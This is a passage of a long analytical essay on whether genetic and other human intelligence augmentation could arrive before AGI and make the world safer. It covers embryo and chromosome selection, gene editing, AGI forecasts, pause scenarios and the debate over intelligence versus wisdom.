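EA Forum's *iterated embryo selection* credits Shulman with describing this form of the idea in 2009. Choosing the best of ten embryos raises the score itself by 1.1 SD, so a gain of 10 SD would take about nine rounds if every round worked as well as the first. Later rounds would probably add less, because selection uses up the variation and the embryos become more closely related. A project would need many donors to avoid inbreeding, and the child might not closely resemble any of them. Gwern guessed that the first such embryos might cost between $1 million and $100 million.

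tsvibt prefers a version that skips the embryos. When the body makes eggs or sperm, cells go through meiosis, a division that shuffles the parent's chromosomes and halves their number. If scientists could make cells do this in a dish and keep the products alive, they could fuse the best ones and start again. He estimates that this would give more than 10 SD of selection in a few months for roughly $100,000. Nobody can do it yet.

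### Choosing chromosomes

An embryo with a good version of one chromosome often has a poor version of another, so the differences between embryos mostly cancel out. Choosing each chromosome separately avoids this. A parent has two versions of each of 23 chromosomes, and a child receives one of each (or a mixture of the two) from both parents, 46 in all. The better of two versions is on average 0.56 SD above the mean for that chromosome. If all chromosomes matter equally, each adds 1/√46 of an SD to the spread of the total score, so always passing on the better version gains

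46 × 0.56 ÷ √46 ≈ 3.8 SD of score,

or about 20 IQ points with a score that explains 12% of the variation. With ten unrelated donors there would be 20 versions of each chromosome, and taking the best two every time would gain about 11 SD.

The difficulty is moving chromosomes. In his survey *Methods for strong human germline engineering*, tsvibt admits that this looks simple mainly to non-biologists like himself. Chromosomes are too small for the usual instruments, a sorting machine would probably break the DNA, and the DNA in sperm is packed too tightly to reach.

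### Editing many variants at once

Editing changes DNA directly. Biologists send molecules such as CRISPR into a cell to cut the DNA at a chosen place or, in a gentler method called base editing, to change one letter without cutting both strands. This could add a useful variant that neither parent carries. But the edit has to change the variant that affects the brain, and a polygenic score often identifies only a variant near it. Each edit would also add very little. If each useful edit added a fifth of an IQ point, a gain of 50 points would take 250 edits.

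Researchers have edited two genes in the same human embryo. The New York Times (2026) reported in June that a team using base editing found none of the extensive damage that CRISPR can cause. But the edits missed some cells, so only part of the body would have carried the change. Biologists have also changed more than 12,000 places in single human stem cells and kept the cells alive. Those places were copies of the same repeated sequence, so a few guide molecules could find them all, whereas each intelligence variant would need its own guide. Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight said in SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* that editing many variants "may be quite a few years away", and he gives priority to lab-grown eggs.

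tsvibt thinks selection is safer in one respect. It reuses long stretches of DNA that living people already carry, while editing can put a variant next to neighbours it has never occurred with.

Cloning would not need a polygenic score. Gwern thought that copying an exceptional person could immediately produce a child 3 to 4 SD above the mean, though no higher than the best available donor. tsvibt leaves cloning out because of its ethical problems and because most adult cells have accumulated genetic damage.

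### From 10 SD to 50 IQ points

tsvibt's estimate of 50 IQ points assumes that one of the strong methods can raise the score by 10 SD. He rounds the correlation down to a third, so 10 SD of score becomes 3.3 SD of IQ. If the effect within families is only 80% as large as the full correlation of 0.35 implies, the gain is about 42 points. He accepts that readers should scale his figures down like this.

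A score 10 SD above the mean could require only a small increase in the share of good variants a person carries. Suppose that 10,000 variants affect IQ equally, and that each has equally common good and bad forms. The average person would have 10,000 good copies out of a possible 20,000, and the SD would be about 71. Somebody 10 SD above the mean would have about 10,700, or 54% instead of 50%. Such a person would almost never arise by chance, but there is plenty of variation left to select.

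### The missing chemical marks

To produce a healthy baby, a cell needs the right chemical marks as well as the right DNA. These marks, which sit on the DNA and on the proteins it wraps around, help determine which genes are active. Eggs and sperm carry special patterns of them, so that some genes, for example, work only from the father's copy and others only from the mother's. A stem cell grown in a dish has the wrong pattern for starting an embryo, and biologists don't fully know what the right pattern is or how to restore it. tsvibt considers this the main bottleneck, well ahead of the need for better scores.

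Animal experiments show how often such methods can fail. Dolly the sheep, born in 1996, was the only lamb from 277 attempts to clone an adult cell. In 2016 Orie Hikabe and colleagues grew mouse eggs entirely in the laboratory and obtained fertile pups, but only about 3% of the embryos survived to birth. Such a failure rate would be unacceptable in people, and some problems might appear only years after birth.

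Chromosome selection might avoid much of this problem if the chromosomes came from natural eggs and sperm, which already have the right marks. tsvibt also wants a primate research centre to check that animals born by these methods are healthy. He thinks the whole effort would be much smaller than a Manhattan Project, but says that he is not a biologist and that he probably has some details wrong.

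### Whether small effects keep adding up

The calculation assumes that each variant's effect doesn't depend on a person's other variants. That works well in the normal range. Gusev cites studies of blood and other traits in which complicated machine-learning methods predicted no better than simple sums. But the relationship could still curve slightly. If the curve reduced the gain at 1 SD by a quarter of an IQ point, researchers could easily miss it in a sample of a few thousand people. If that reduction grew with the square of the distance, it would reach 25 points at 10 SD, half of tsvibt's estimate.

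Farm animal breeding suggests that genetic effects can keep adding up over very large changes. In 2014 Martin Zuidhof and colleagues raised a 1957 breed of chicken and a 2005 breed on the same feed. At eight weeks the older breed weighed 0.9 kilograms and the newer one weighed 4.2. However, fast-growing chickens are prone to lameness and heart failure. Breeders also took decades to produce them and discarded the birds that did badly in each generation, a check that a laboratory making the whole change at once would not have. tsvibt suggests trying to make such changes in animals in one step, which would test his assumption much better than any further study of people with ordinary scores.

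### Harm to other traits

Many variants affect more than one trait. Gusev quotes genetic correlations of 0.21 between IQ and autism and −0.25 between IQ and conscientiousness. Education has a genetic correlation of 0.28 with bipolar disorder, and he calculates that choosing the best of ten embryos for education could make that disorder 1.4 times as likely. Stronger methods could do more damage. Moving children half an SD towards a condition that affects 2% of people would raise the rate among them to about 6%.

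A study of more than 5,000 American children of European descent is somewhat reassuring. Those whose DNA predicted a higher IQ had fewer symptoms of attention problems and psychosis, and no more signs of autism than the others. Parents could also select against known risks while selecting for IQ, and tsvibt argues that strong methods would let them do this without giving up much IQ. But this can protect a child only from risks that someone has measured. The study also covered only children within the normal range, so it isn't evidence about what happens at 10 SD.

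### Editing the adult brain

Gene editing in adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, and adults can consent to it. tsvibt's optimistic upper limit for the gain is 2 or 3 SD, or 30 to 45 IQ points. Some of the relevant genes act before birth or in childhood, and an adult brain is past the periods when it learns certain things most easily.

The harder problem is getting the editing molecules into the brain. The brain has about 86 billion neurons, and the lining of its blood vessels keeps most large molecules out. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia corrected a single letter of DNA in a baby's liver, using tiny fat particles that collect in the liver naturally. No delivery method reaches most of the brain as easily. If the effects add up across cells, editing a fifth of the neurons would give roughly a fifth of the gain from editing all of them. The editing molecules also occasionally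 damage DNA, and an error in one neuron in a million would still affect 86,000 neurons.

### The law and the industry in 2026

Choosing embryos by predicted IQ is legal in the United States, and a small industry offers it. NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026) reports that Herasight predicts IQ, Nucleus Genomics offers a longer list of traits, and Orchid Health screens only for disease. Screening costs up to $50,000, plus thousands more for IVF. The companies say they have scored thousands of embryos and helped produce dozens of babies, possibly hundreds.

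The main American organisations for medical genetics and reproductive medicine advise against polygenic embryo screening, and told NPR that the scores are not yet reliable enough. Susan Klugman, a former president of the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics, worries that parents choosing a trait might unknowingly choose a disease as well. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, a review from May 2026, says that fertility clinics do not offer the screening as standard care. In September, *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening* concluded from a study of breast-cancer scores that clinics should not use the screening on its own.

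The law is much stricter about editing embryos. In 2020 Françoise Baylis and colleagues found 75 countries that prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo and none that expressly allowed it. Britain bans it, and China made it a crime in 2021. The United States has no outright ban, but since 2015 Congress has used the FDA's budget to stop the agency from considering any application for a trial. In May 2025 three international organisations for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium.

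Investors have become interested all the same. Two American companies, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, announced in 2025 that they would work on embryo editing. Both said they wanted to prevent disease, not raise intelligence. Preventive had raised about $30 million, and its reported backers included Sam Altman.

It is less clear how these laws would treat a child whose chromosomes were chosen without editing their DNA. Current British law does not allow clinics to use lab-grown eggs or sperm, because it permits only those that come from a person's ovaries or testicles.

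## Whether augmentation would arrive in time

The methods most likely to raise intelligence by a large amount are also the slowest, because they start with an embryo, and the child must then grow up and master a field. If AGI arrives in 2030, there will be no strongly enhanced children yet, and if it arrives in 2045, the oldest will still be at school. tsvibt accepts this, writing in the *FAQ* that genetic enhancement would be "almost totally useless" if AGI came within 15 years.

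### AI that helps to build AI

The objection grew stronger during 2026 because AI now does part of the work of improving AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day its human researchers worked, though people still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

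In November OpenAI published a follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports its main figures. In October agents finished, without help, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Agents did well at watching training runs for problems (79%) and badly at writing the code that serves finished models to users (25%). Researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the rise may not come from greater ability alone.

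Doing more tasks does not necessarily mean making faster progress, so METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, tried to estimate how much Anthropic's overall progress had sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential evidence, but before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), METR thinks Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributes perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

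### When forecasters expect AGI

Forecasts of AGI now differ by decades. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting world events. It defines AGI as an AI that can beat a very good professional at nearly all the tasks in every desk job, for no more than five times the cost. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the typical expert in spring 2026 gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. If AGI did arrive by then, the expert's median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives overall chances of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The corresponding median for superforecasters was 2047.

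Lifland and colleagues, at the AI Futures Project, expect advanced AI much sooner. In November they forecast that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed AI development. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that an AI able to do all office work would arrive before 2028. Their dates have moved a good deal this year. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had already brought forward Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that replaces human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. METR's report was the biggest influence on the November forecast, so if METR is wrong, the forecast may well be too.

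Recent experience favours the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and experts had underestimated it by less. Todd himself had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it scored 94% by September. Only the heads of AI companies tended to overestimate progress, and what they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months.

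These misses were in forecasts of benchmarks and revenue over a year or two. Todd also correctly predicted that AI would have little effect on employment and economic output by now. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* cautions that people who are good at predicting current events may not be good at predicting something radically new decades ahead. The panel's dates are probably too late, but we can't tell from its record whether they are off by three years or twenty.

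### The case against being sure

tsvibt doesn't think anyone should be more than about 80% confident of AGI within 15 years. Current AI needs far more examples than a person does to learn something, he argues, and seldom produces good new concepts. He attributes most of its rapid rise to copying skills from an enormous stock of human writing. That stock contains the results of human intelligence, so an AI could absorb the results without acquiring the ability that produced them. He also expects AI to give little help with the most important research, because writing code was never what held it back.

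Mathematical results from 2026 count against the first part of this argument. Todd reports that in the late 2024 survey presented in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the median answer was that AI would solve an open problem of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize in about 2054. He adds that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians may take several years to validate the result, and that it had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. Nobody had solved these problems before, so AI can't have copied the answers.

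tsvibt could reply that mathematics is unusually favourable to AI. A computer can check a proof, so a company can train its model on millions of attempts and reward those that succeed. The tests of research judgement described earlier fit this reply, since models did poorly at choosing between safety proposals that nobody could check automatically. But much of AI research resembles mathematics in this respect. A researcher who changes how a model learns can train a small one and see within hours whether it improved. If AGI needs only a long series of such improvements, AI may find them quickly. If it needs a new theory of learning, the results of 2026 say much less about when it will come.

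METR's estimate is more awkward for him because he expected AI's help with coding to make little difference to the research that matters. He might answer that METR measured the progress of existing methods, which may never lead to what he means by AGI. That possibility is a reason to leave some room for a date decades away, though it is a poor reason to expect one.

### A timetable for each method

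tsvibt has estimated that developing the technology for strong genetic enhancement would take 5 to 10 years and $200 million to $1 billion. That leaves out safety trials, changes in the law and the children's growing up. The table adds these and does the same for the other methods, counting from the start of 2027. Every range marked "guess" is a rough judgement that could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

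| Method | Research (years) | Trials and approval (years) | Growing up or training (years) | Useful work begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing stimulants | None | None | None | Now, with a gain of about 3 IQ points at best |
| New drug | 5–10 (guess) | 6–10 (guess) | None | 2038–2047, if such a drug exists |
| Implant with a million connections | 10–15 (guess) | 5–10 (guess) | 1–3 (guess) | 2043–2055, if it works |
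| Gene editing in adults | 10–20 (guess) | 5–10 (guess) | 1–5 (guess) | 2043–2062, if it works |
| Embryo selection as clinics offer it now | None | None | 21–26 | 2048–2053, with a gain of up to 9 points |
| Strong genetic methods | 5–10 (tsvibt) | 2–10 (guess) | 21–26 | 2055–2073 |

The 21 to 26 years include the pregnancy. John von Neumann published his definition of the ordinal numbers at 19, and Einstein published special relativity at 26, so very able people can start early. But in 2010 the economist Benjamin Jones found that the age at which people made notable discoveries and inventions had risen by about six years over the twentieth century, apparently because they had more to learn first. If the enhanced people then took ten years to solve the problem, the strong genetic methods would make the world safer in 2065 at the earliest.

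Adult methods look faster because they don't require waiting for children to grow up, and tsvibt says he would probably switch to them if there were a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Without one, he expects them to take decades too. Geneticists can learn from billions of existing people, but each test of a new brain treatment takes perhaps a year and gives one result. Animal tests can show whether a treatment is safe but not whether it would make a person better at philosophy. tsvibt also suspects that each tenfold increase in the number of electrodes could take several years of research, and going from a thousand connections to a million would take three such increases.

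Money could shorten the research, but not the time the children would take to grow up. The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to spend at most $4 million on enhancement in its 2026 round. At that amount per year, it would take 50 years to raise the low end of tsvibt's range, $200 million, and 250 years to raise the high end, $1 billion. Merge Labs raised $252 million at its launch, so investors who want the result could easily afford the low end.

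### What ten years would be worth

tsvibt replies that enhancement could be valuable even if it will probably come too late. He uses a hazard rate, the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. With a constant hazard rate h, the chance of getting through n years without AGI is (1 − h) multiplied by itself n times. Suppose that AGI would kill everyone, and that enhanced people would make the world safe in year 50. Getting them ready by year 40 instead would then save the world in every case where AGI would have arrived between those years:

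benefit = (1 − h)^40 − (1 − h)^50.

| Yearly chance of AGI (h) | Even odds of AGI within | No AGI by year 40 | No AGI by year 50 | Benefit of being ready ten years sooner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 years | 44.6% | 36.4% | 8.2 points |
| 5% | 14 years | 12.9% | 7.7% | 5.2 points |
| 10% | 7 years | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1.0 point |
| 20% | 3 years | 0.013% | 0.001% | 0.01 point |

The benefit is greatest when the yearly chance of AGI arriving is about 2.2%. If the chance is lower, AGI is less likely to arrive during those ten years, and if it is higher, AGI is more likely to have arrived before them. The expert panel's dates imply a yearly chance of roughly 2%, so anyone who trusts the panel should find the argument very persuasive. Lifland and colleagues put the yearly chance at 30 to 60% for the next year or so. If it stayed that high, speeding up enhancement by ten years would be worth almost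 nothing.

### Adding a pause

A slowdown changes the sum completely. Suppose that governments stop AGI altogether for P years, and that enhanced people are ready to make the world safe in year T. AGI then has only T − P years in which to arrive, and the chance of getting through them is

(1 − h)^(T − P).

Taking a year off T has the same effect as adding a year to P, so tsvibt values them equally. The next table assumes the enhanced people are ready in year 40.

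| Yearly chance of AGI without a pause | Chance of success with no pause | With a 30-year pause | With a 31-year pause, or augmentation a year sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 45% | 82% | 83% |
| 5% | 13% | 60% | 63% |
| 10% | 1.5% | 35% | 39% |
| 20% | 0.01% | 11% | 13% |

The bottom row matters most to anyone who thinks AGI is close. At 20% a year and with no pause, having the enhanced people ready in year 30 instead of year 40 would raise the chance of success from 0.01% to 0.1%. With a 30-year pause, it would raise the chance from 11% to 100%. So someone who expects AGI soon has little reason to fund augmentation without a pause, but a strong reason to fund it if a long pause looks likely.

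If a pause reduces the yearly risk without eliminating it, extending the pause by a year helps slightly less than achieving augmentation a year sooner. Suppose the pause cuts the risk from 20% to 2%. A thirty-year pause would then give a 5.9% chance of success. A thirty-first year would raise this to 7.2%, while achieving augmentation a year sooner would raise it to 7.3%, because that removes a whole year of risk rather than most of one. The practical difference is much larger. Faster work can save only the years of research and trials, which the timetable puts at 7 to 20 for strong genetic methods. A pause has no such limit, but it needs the agreement of governments that have so far considered delays of months.

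### Where the model is too simple

Assuming a constant yearly chance of AGI is convenient but unrealistic. If AI companies keep growing for fifteen years without producing AGI, that would be good evidence that AGI is harder than it looked, and the estimated yearly chance should fall. tsvibt assumes something like this in *HIA and X-risk part 2*, giving AGI a substantial chance of arriving within ten years and a substantial chance of taking many decades.

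This helps his argument a great deal. Someone might see a two-thirds chance that current methods lead to AGI, with a 50% chance of success each year, and a one-third chance that AGI needs new ideas, which have a 2% chance of turning up each year. This puts the odds of AGI within two years at slightly better than even. Yet having augmentation ready in year 40 instead of year 50 raises the chance that it arrives before AGI by 2.7 percentage points, a third of the 8.2 in the first table. If the yearly chance were constant and gave the same two-year odds, the gain would be less than a ten-thousandth of a point. In the two-thirds of cases where current methods lead to AGI, augmentation without a pause still does nothing. People who expect AGI very soon should therefore ask how likely they are to be wrong about how AI works, since nearly all the value of augmentation lies in that possibility.

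The calculation also assumes that AGI is fatal and that augmentation works. If unaligned AGI had a 50% chance of killing everyone, and augmentation had a 20% chance of producing people who could prevent it, the 5.2 points at a yearly chance of 5% would shrink to about half a point. Half a point of risk to 8 billion people is still 40 million expected deaths, so tsvibt can fairly say that this is worth a billion dollars. But the same money might do more if spent on alignment or on making a pause possible, and the model doesn't compare these options.

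Augmentation could itself change the yearly chance of AGI. tsvibt worries that AI companies might hurry to build AGI before enhanced people could replace or restrain them, and that a government might race towards AGI if a rival had augmentation and would not share it. Either could happen while the enhanced children were still at school.

### Whether AI could speed up the biology

AI that falls short of AGI might speed up the development of augmentation. In an October 2024 essay, Amodei predicted that powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. But he meant AI smarter than Nobel prizewinners in most fields, so the danger people fear from AGI would already be present by the time such AI helped with augmentation.

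Weaker AI can still help with the early stages. The main obstacle to the strong genetic methods is putting the right chemical marks on a cell's DNA, and tsvibt points out that researchers get results on problems like this fairly quickly and can use animals for most of the tests. AI could read the literature, propose recipes and analyse thousands of cells, but it can't make the cells grow faster. When Chika Yamashiro and colleagues turned human stem cells into early precursors of eggs in 2018, the cells needed about four months in the dish.

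Testing a drug can take longer than designing it. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to find a target for a lung disease and design a drug for it in about 18 months, finishing in early 2021. In June 2025, more than four years later, it published the results of a 12-week trial on 71 patients. A drug to make healthy people cleverer would need longer and larger trials, because regulators accept less risk for people who are not ill.

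AI can speed up genetic methods only so much, because the children would still take years to grow up. Suppose that the technology needs 36 years: ten of research, five of safety testing and 21 for the first children to be born and grow up. Research that went ten times faster would cut the total to 27. If the yearly chance of AGI stayed at 5%, the chance of getting that far without AGI would rise from 16% to 25%. But the same AI would probably speed up AI research as well. If the yearly chance of AGI doubled to 10%, the chance of getting through the 27 years without it would be only 6%, lower than the 16% without AI's help. AI would clearly improve augmentation's chances only if biologists could use it while its further development was stopped, which a halt that left existing models in use would allow.

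Testing on people would still be slow. tsvibt thinks genetic methods probably don't need a full trial of whether they raise intelligence, because the existing population already provides the data. That is reasonable for a gain of a few points, but much less so for a polygenic score 10 SD above the mean, which is far outside anything in the data. Parents and regulators might well want to see how the first children turned out, which would take years. Ian Deary and colleagues found that Scottish people's intelligence test scores at 11 correlated at 0.63 with their scores at 77, so testing at 11 would give a fair idea of whether the method had worked. Some health problems might take much longer to appear. On the most optimistic dates in the timetable, the first strongly enhanced children would turn 11 around 2046. If most parents waited until then, the large numbers of enhanced people that tsvibt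 hopes for would not start work until about 2067.

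## Whether smarter people would make the world safer

Even if enhanced people started work before anyone built AGI, some of them might build it themselves. Intelligence helps with any hard problem, and AI companies pay much better than the organisations trying to restrain them. tsvibt took this possibility seriously, and in *HIA and X-risk part 2* he listed every way he could think of that his own project might do harm, though he doubts many of them. Ordinary human motives are not enough to keep enhanced people from building AGI, because the people now building AI have those motives too.

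### The reversal test

The best-known general defence of augmentation is Bostrom and Ord's *The Reversal Test* (2006). They suspect that many objections to augmentation rest on status quo bias, a mistaken preference for things as they are. They cite a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, in which most of each group preferred the supply they already had. Among customers with a very reliable supply, 60% preferred to keep it and 6% wanted the cheaper, less reliable one. Among customers with the less reliable supply, 58% preferred to keep it and 6% wanted the reliable one.

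The test is for people who think that raising intelligence would do more harm than good. When asked whether lowering it would do more good than harm, most say no. They must then believe that the present level is about the best possible, and they need to explain why, because only a few points on a long scale can be better than the levels on both sides. tsvibt applies this to AI. He argues that making people less smart would not reduce the danger and that the present level is unlikely to be the safest, so raising it would probably help. He adds that this is not really a proof.

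The first of those lines is the weakest. Less able people might never have invented the computer, and Wei Dai supposed that the risk rises with the builders' intelligence before it falls. Anyone who agrees with him can answer that a slightly less intelligent world would have been safer, so the test won't persuade them. The test is stronger now than it was in 2011 because AI already does much of the work of improving AI. Less intelligent people would still have the machines and would be worse at checking them.

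Clarke (2016) argues that opponents of enhancement can explain their position in a way that Bostrom and Ord missed, and that the reversal test is useful in fewer cases than they thought. tsvibt himself offers one such explanation. Laws, schools and professions developed around people as they are, and whatever ability society has to restrain dangerous technology depends on these institutions. A fast rise in intelligence could break them. Colleagues and inspectors are used to spotting lies and overconfidence in people like themselves, and might miss both in someone far cleverer. Countries quarrelling over enhancement might also neglect a treaty on AI.

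Bostrom and Ord call such problems transition costs, and reply that society would face them only once, while the benefits would last for ever. They also imagine a poison that gets into the water and causes mild brain damage, which scientists offset with a permanent genetic enhancement. Years later the poison begins to clear, so everyone will become cleverer than before. Hardly anyone would add more poison to prevent that, so Bostrom and Ord conclude that people should welcome the same gain without the poison.

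The reversal test works well for a gain of a few IQ points, but less well for the much larger gain tsvibt wants. Bostrom and Ord concede in a footnote that the test gives a less definite verdict on very large changes, because a wide range is more likely to include a point past which further increases make things worse. The upheaval of the transition would happen only once, but it could still do great harm if somebody built a dangerous AI during it.

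If 1% of the world's babies, about 1.3 million a year, gained 50 IQ points, there would be 26 million enhanced people after 20 years. They would make up a third of 1% of the population, and the oldest would just be starting work, so elections and most workplaces would hardly change. But about 6.5 million of them would have IQs above 160, a level that only some 250,000 people reach today, so mathematics and AI research could change very suddenly.

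### What augmentation would speed up most

Augmentation would speed up many kinds of work at once, and tsvibt judges it by which kinds it would speed up most. Suppose that at today's pace AGI is 30 years away and a way to make it safe is 60 years away. If augmentation doubled the pace of both, AGI would arrive in 15 years and the safe method in 30, so AGI would still come first. For the safe method to come first, augmentation would have to speed up safety work more than twice as much as AI development.

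A formula from computing, Amdahl's law, shows why some work would gain more than other work. If a share p of a job depends on hard thinking, and augmentation makes that part k times faster, the whole job goes

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/k)

times faster. The table takes k as 5, and the shares are invented.

| Work | Share that depends on hard thinking | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Persuading the public and passing laws | 30% | 1.3 times |
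| Running AI training on a larger scale | 50% | 1.7 times |
| Finding new ideas for AI | 80% | 2.8 times |
| Alignment research | 90% | 3.6 times |

Regulation gains least because politicians need time to understand the danger, lobbyists get in the way, and nearly all voters would be unenhanced. The last row gives reason for hope, but tsvibt fears that alignment also depends on patience, humility and the ability to find flaws in one's own reasoning, none of which IQ tests measure. If these traits made up half the work, alignment would go only 1.7 times faster and fall behind the search for new AI ideas.

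The two fields also differ in how they use people. AI developers can quickly see whether something works, and a new training method can be combined with dozens of existing models, so thousands of people can work in parallel. In alignment, tsvibt argues, the most important problems appear only in an actual AGI, and a new idea often only rules something out. He compares it to the P versus NP problem in computer science, where theorists have proved that whole families of arguments cannot work. A newcomer has to learn all those dead ends before doing anything useful. On this view, alignment gains mainly from a few extremely able people, while AI development also gains from many fairly able ones, so weak augmentation could be worse than none.

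Chen and colleagues' AI agents did get quick feedback and work side by side on alignment, but only on problems with test scores. The alignment problems tsvibt is talking about don't have them.

He also worries that enhanced people might choose to work on AI, because clever people tend to like technical, ambitious work that they can do alone. The children would grow up hearing warnings about AI, but they would also know that AI companies pay well. Parents who use a controversial technology may be more willing than most to break other rules, and a government that ignored a ban on enhancement might ignore one on AI. An early group of enhanced people who all knew one another could share the same mistakes and be very good at persuading others to make them.

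This danger depends on whether AI is halted. If it isn't, machines will probably be doing most AI research before any strongly enhanced child is old enough to join in, and one more human researcher would make little difference. The danger is greatest during a long halt, which supporters of the proposal want, because an able person with an ordinary computer might find a method that works within the legal limits.

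### Why tsvibt still expects a benefit

tsvibt's main reason is that doing good usually takes more knowledge than doing harm. Anyone with a knife can cut into a patient, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. Making nuclear material melt down is easier than getting usable power from it. He concludes that a world with more ideas gains more good outcomes than bad ones.

The comparison with the knife is a little misleading, because building an AGI of any kind is extremely difficult. Harmful AGI may well need fewer new ideas than safe AGI. If so, and if people are still a few ideas short of both, smarter people will reach the harmful kind first. The argument that smarter people would make the world safer is stronger if dangerous AI is already within reach of ordinary researchers, as many now believe. In that case, extra intelligence can greatly improve the defence without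 adding much to the danger.

tsvibt also expects the wealth that enhanced people create to do more than weaken the motive for building AGI. A richer society could spend more on watching AI developers, and might treat its cleverest children better. He suspects that boredom and bullying at school push some of them towards projects that upend the world, though he says the share could be 4% or 40%. Recent history is not encouraging. The richest companies in the richest country in history are leading the race to AGI, and their wealth is what pays for the data centres.

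Finally, smarter researchers might see the danger for themselves. People who understand infection recoil from a needle that has just been in an infected patient's arm, even though they can't see the virus. tsvibt hopes that people who understood AI equally well would react the same way to AGI. AI researchers who can now dismiss critics as ignorant would also find that harder if many obviously smarter people agreed with the critics.

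However, very able people who know the field well still disagree about the danger. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio have since warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and LeCun has dismissed the idea. Seeing the danger also doesn't make people stop. Amodei sees it and still runs Anthropic. Even if smarter people in his position understood the risk, they would still need a way to stop together.

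### Millions of clever people already exist

Wei Dai raised a harder objection in the discussion of *HIA and X-risk part 2*. He pointed out that about 11 million people have IQs above 145, and almost none of them are doing anything about the risk from AI. Ten years ago they might not have thought about it, but that no longer explains their inaction. Wei Dai therefore suspects that intelligence has surprisingly little to do with strategic competence, the ability to see which problems matter and what to do about them. If so, enhanced people might create new strategic problems faster than they solved them.

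Another commenter objected that 11 million is too many, because test makers set the average of 100 in rich, healthy countries. Revised estimates in the discussion ranged from 1 million to 7.5 million. Much of the world lacks good data, but any of these numbers is large enough to support Wei Dai's point.

Suppose that 3,000 people work on AI risk and that 1,000 of them have IQs above 145. Then one in 11,000 people with IQs that high works on AI risk, compared with one in 4 million other people. On these guesses, high intelligence, or the education that often comes with it, makes people more than 300 times as likely to do this work. But a million enhanced people who behaved like today's very able people would add only about 90 workers on AI risk, and probably far more at AI companies.

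One commenter replied that Wei Dai had asked a good question, but that the answer probably still favours augmentation. The commenter added that it would be worth learning to influence other traits, through good parenting or perhaps genetics, and improving the culture the children grow up in. Another thought humans were barely clever enough to have technology, so even 20 or 30 more IQ points might make a real difference to how well they cope. Wei Dai still favours augmentation, but his objection is a reason to expect less from it and to care a great deal about what enhanced people learn as children.

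### Cleverness without wisdom

tsvibt compares a gain in IQ alone to giving a three-year-old the strength of an adult. With an adult's self-control as well, the child would do little damage. Without it, the result would be a disaster. Genetic methods can raise only what researchers can measure, and nobody has a good test of wisdom.

Keith Stanovich, whose research Muehlhauser cited, has tested how far good judgement is distinct from IQ. In an experiment published in 2008, he and Richard West told American students about a car that was unusually likely to kill the people in any car it hit. When the car was German, 78% of students thought the United States should ban it, but when it was American, only 51% thought Germany should ban it. Students with higher scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test, were just as biased towards their own country. This matters for AI because a researcher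 who judges whether an employer's new model is safe also has a stake in the answer.

Other kinds of rationality correlate much more strongly with IQ. In 2016 Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak published a long test of rational thinking, much of it about probability and scientific reasoning. Scores on the test had a correlation of about 0.7 with mental ability. At that correlation, people 3 SD above average in IQ would on average be 2.1 SD above average in rationality. If wisdom's correlation with IQ were only 0.3, the same people would on average be 0.9 SD above average in wisdom, and about one in six of them would be below average.

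These correlations come from ordinary people, mostly students and volunteers, and nobody knows whether they hold at 7 standard deviations above the mean. They also do not show that raising someone's IQ would make them more rational, because good schooling may improve both. But the results do undermine the idea that very high intelligence would by itself end self-deception, as Yudkowsky and Soares hope it would in people smarter than Einstein.

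Evidence about the most able people comes from a study begun in 1971 and now led by David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow. In 2013 they and Harrison Kell reported on 320 Americans who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 in mathematical or verbal reasoning before age 13, equivalent to an IQ of about 156. By age 38, 44% had doctorates, compared with about 2% of Americans. Even within the top 1%, the most able quarter published more and took out more patents than the least able quarter.

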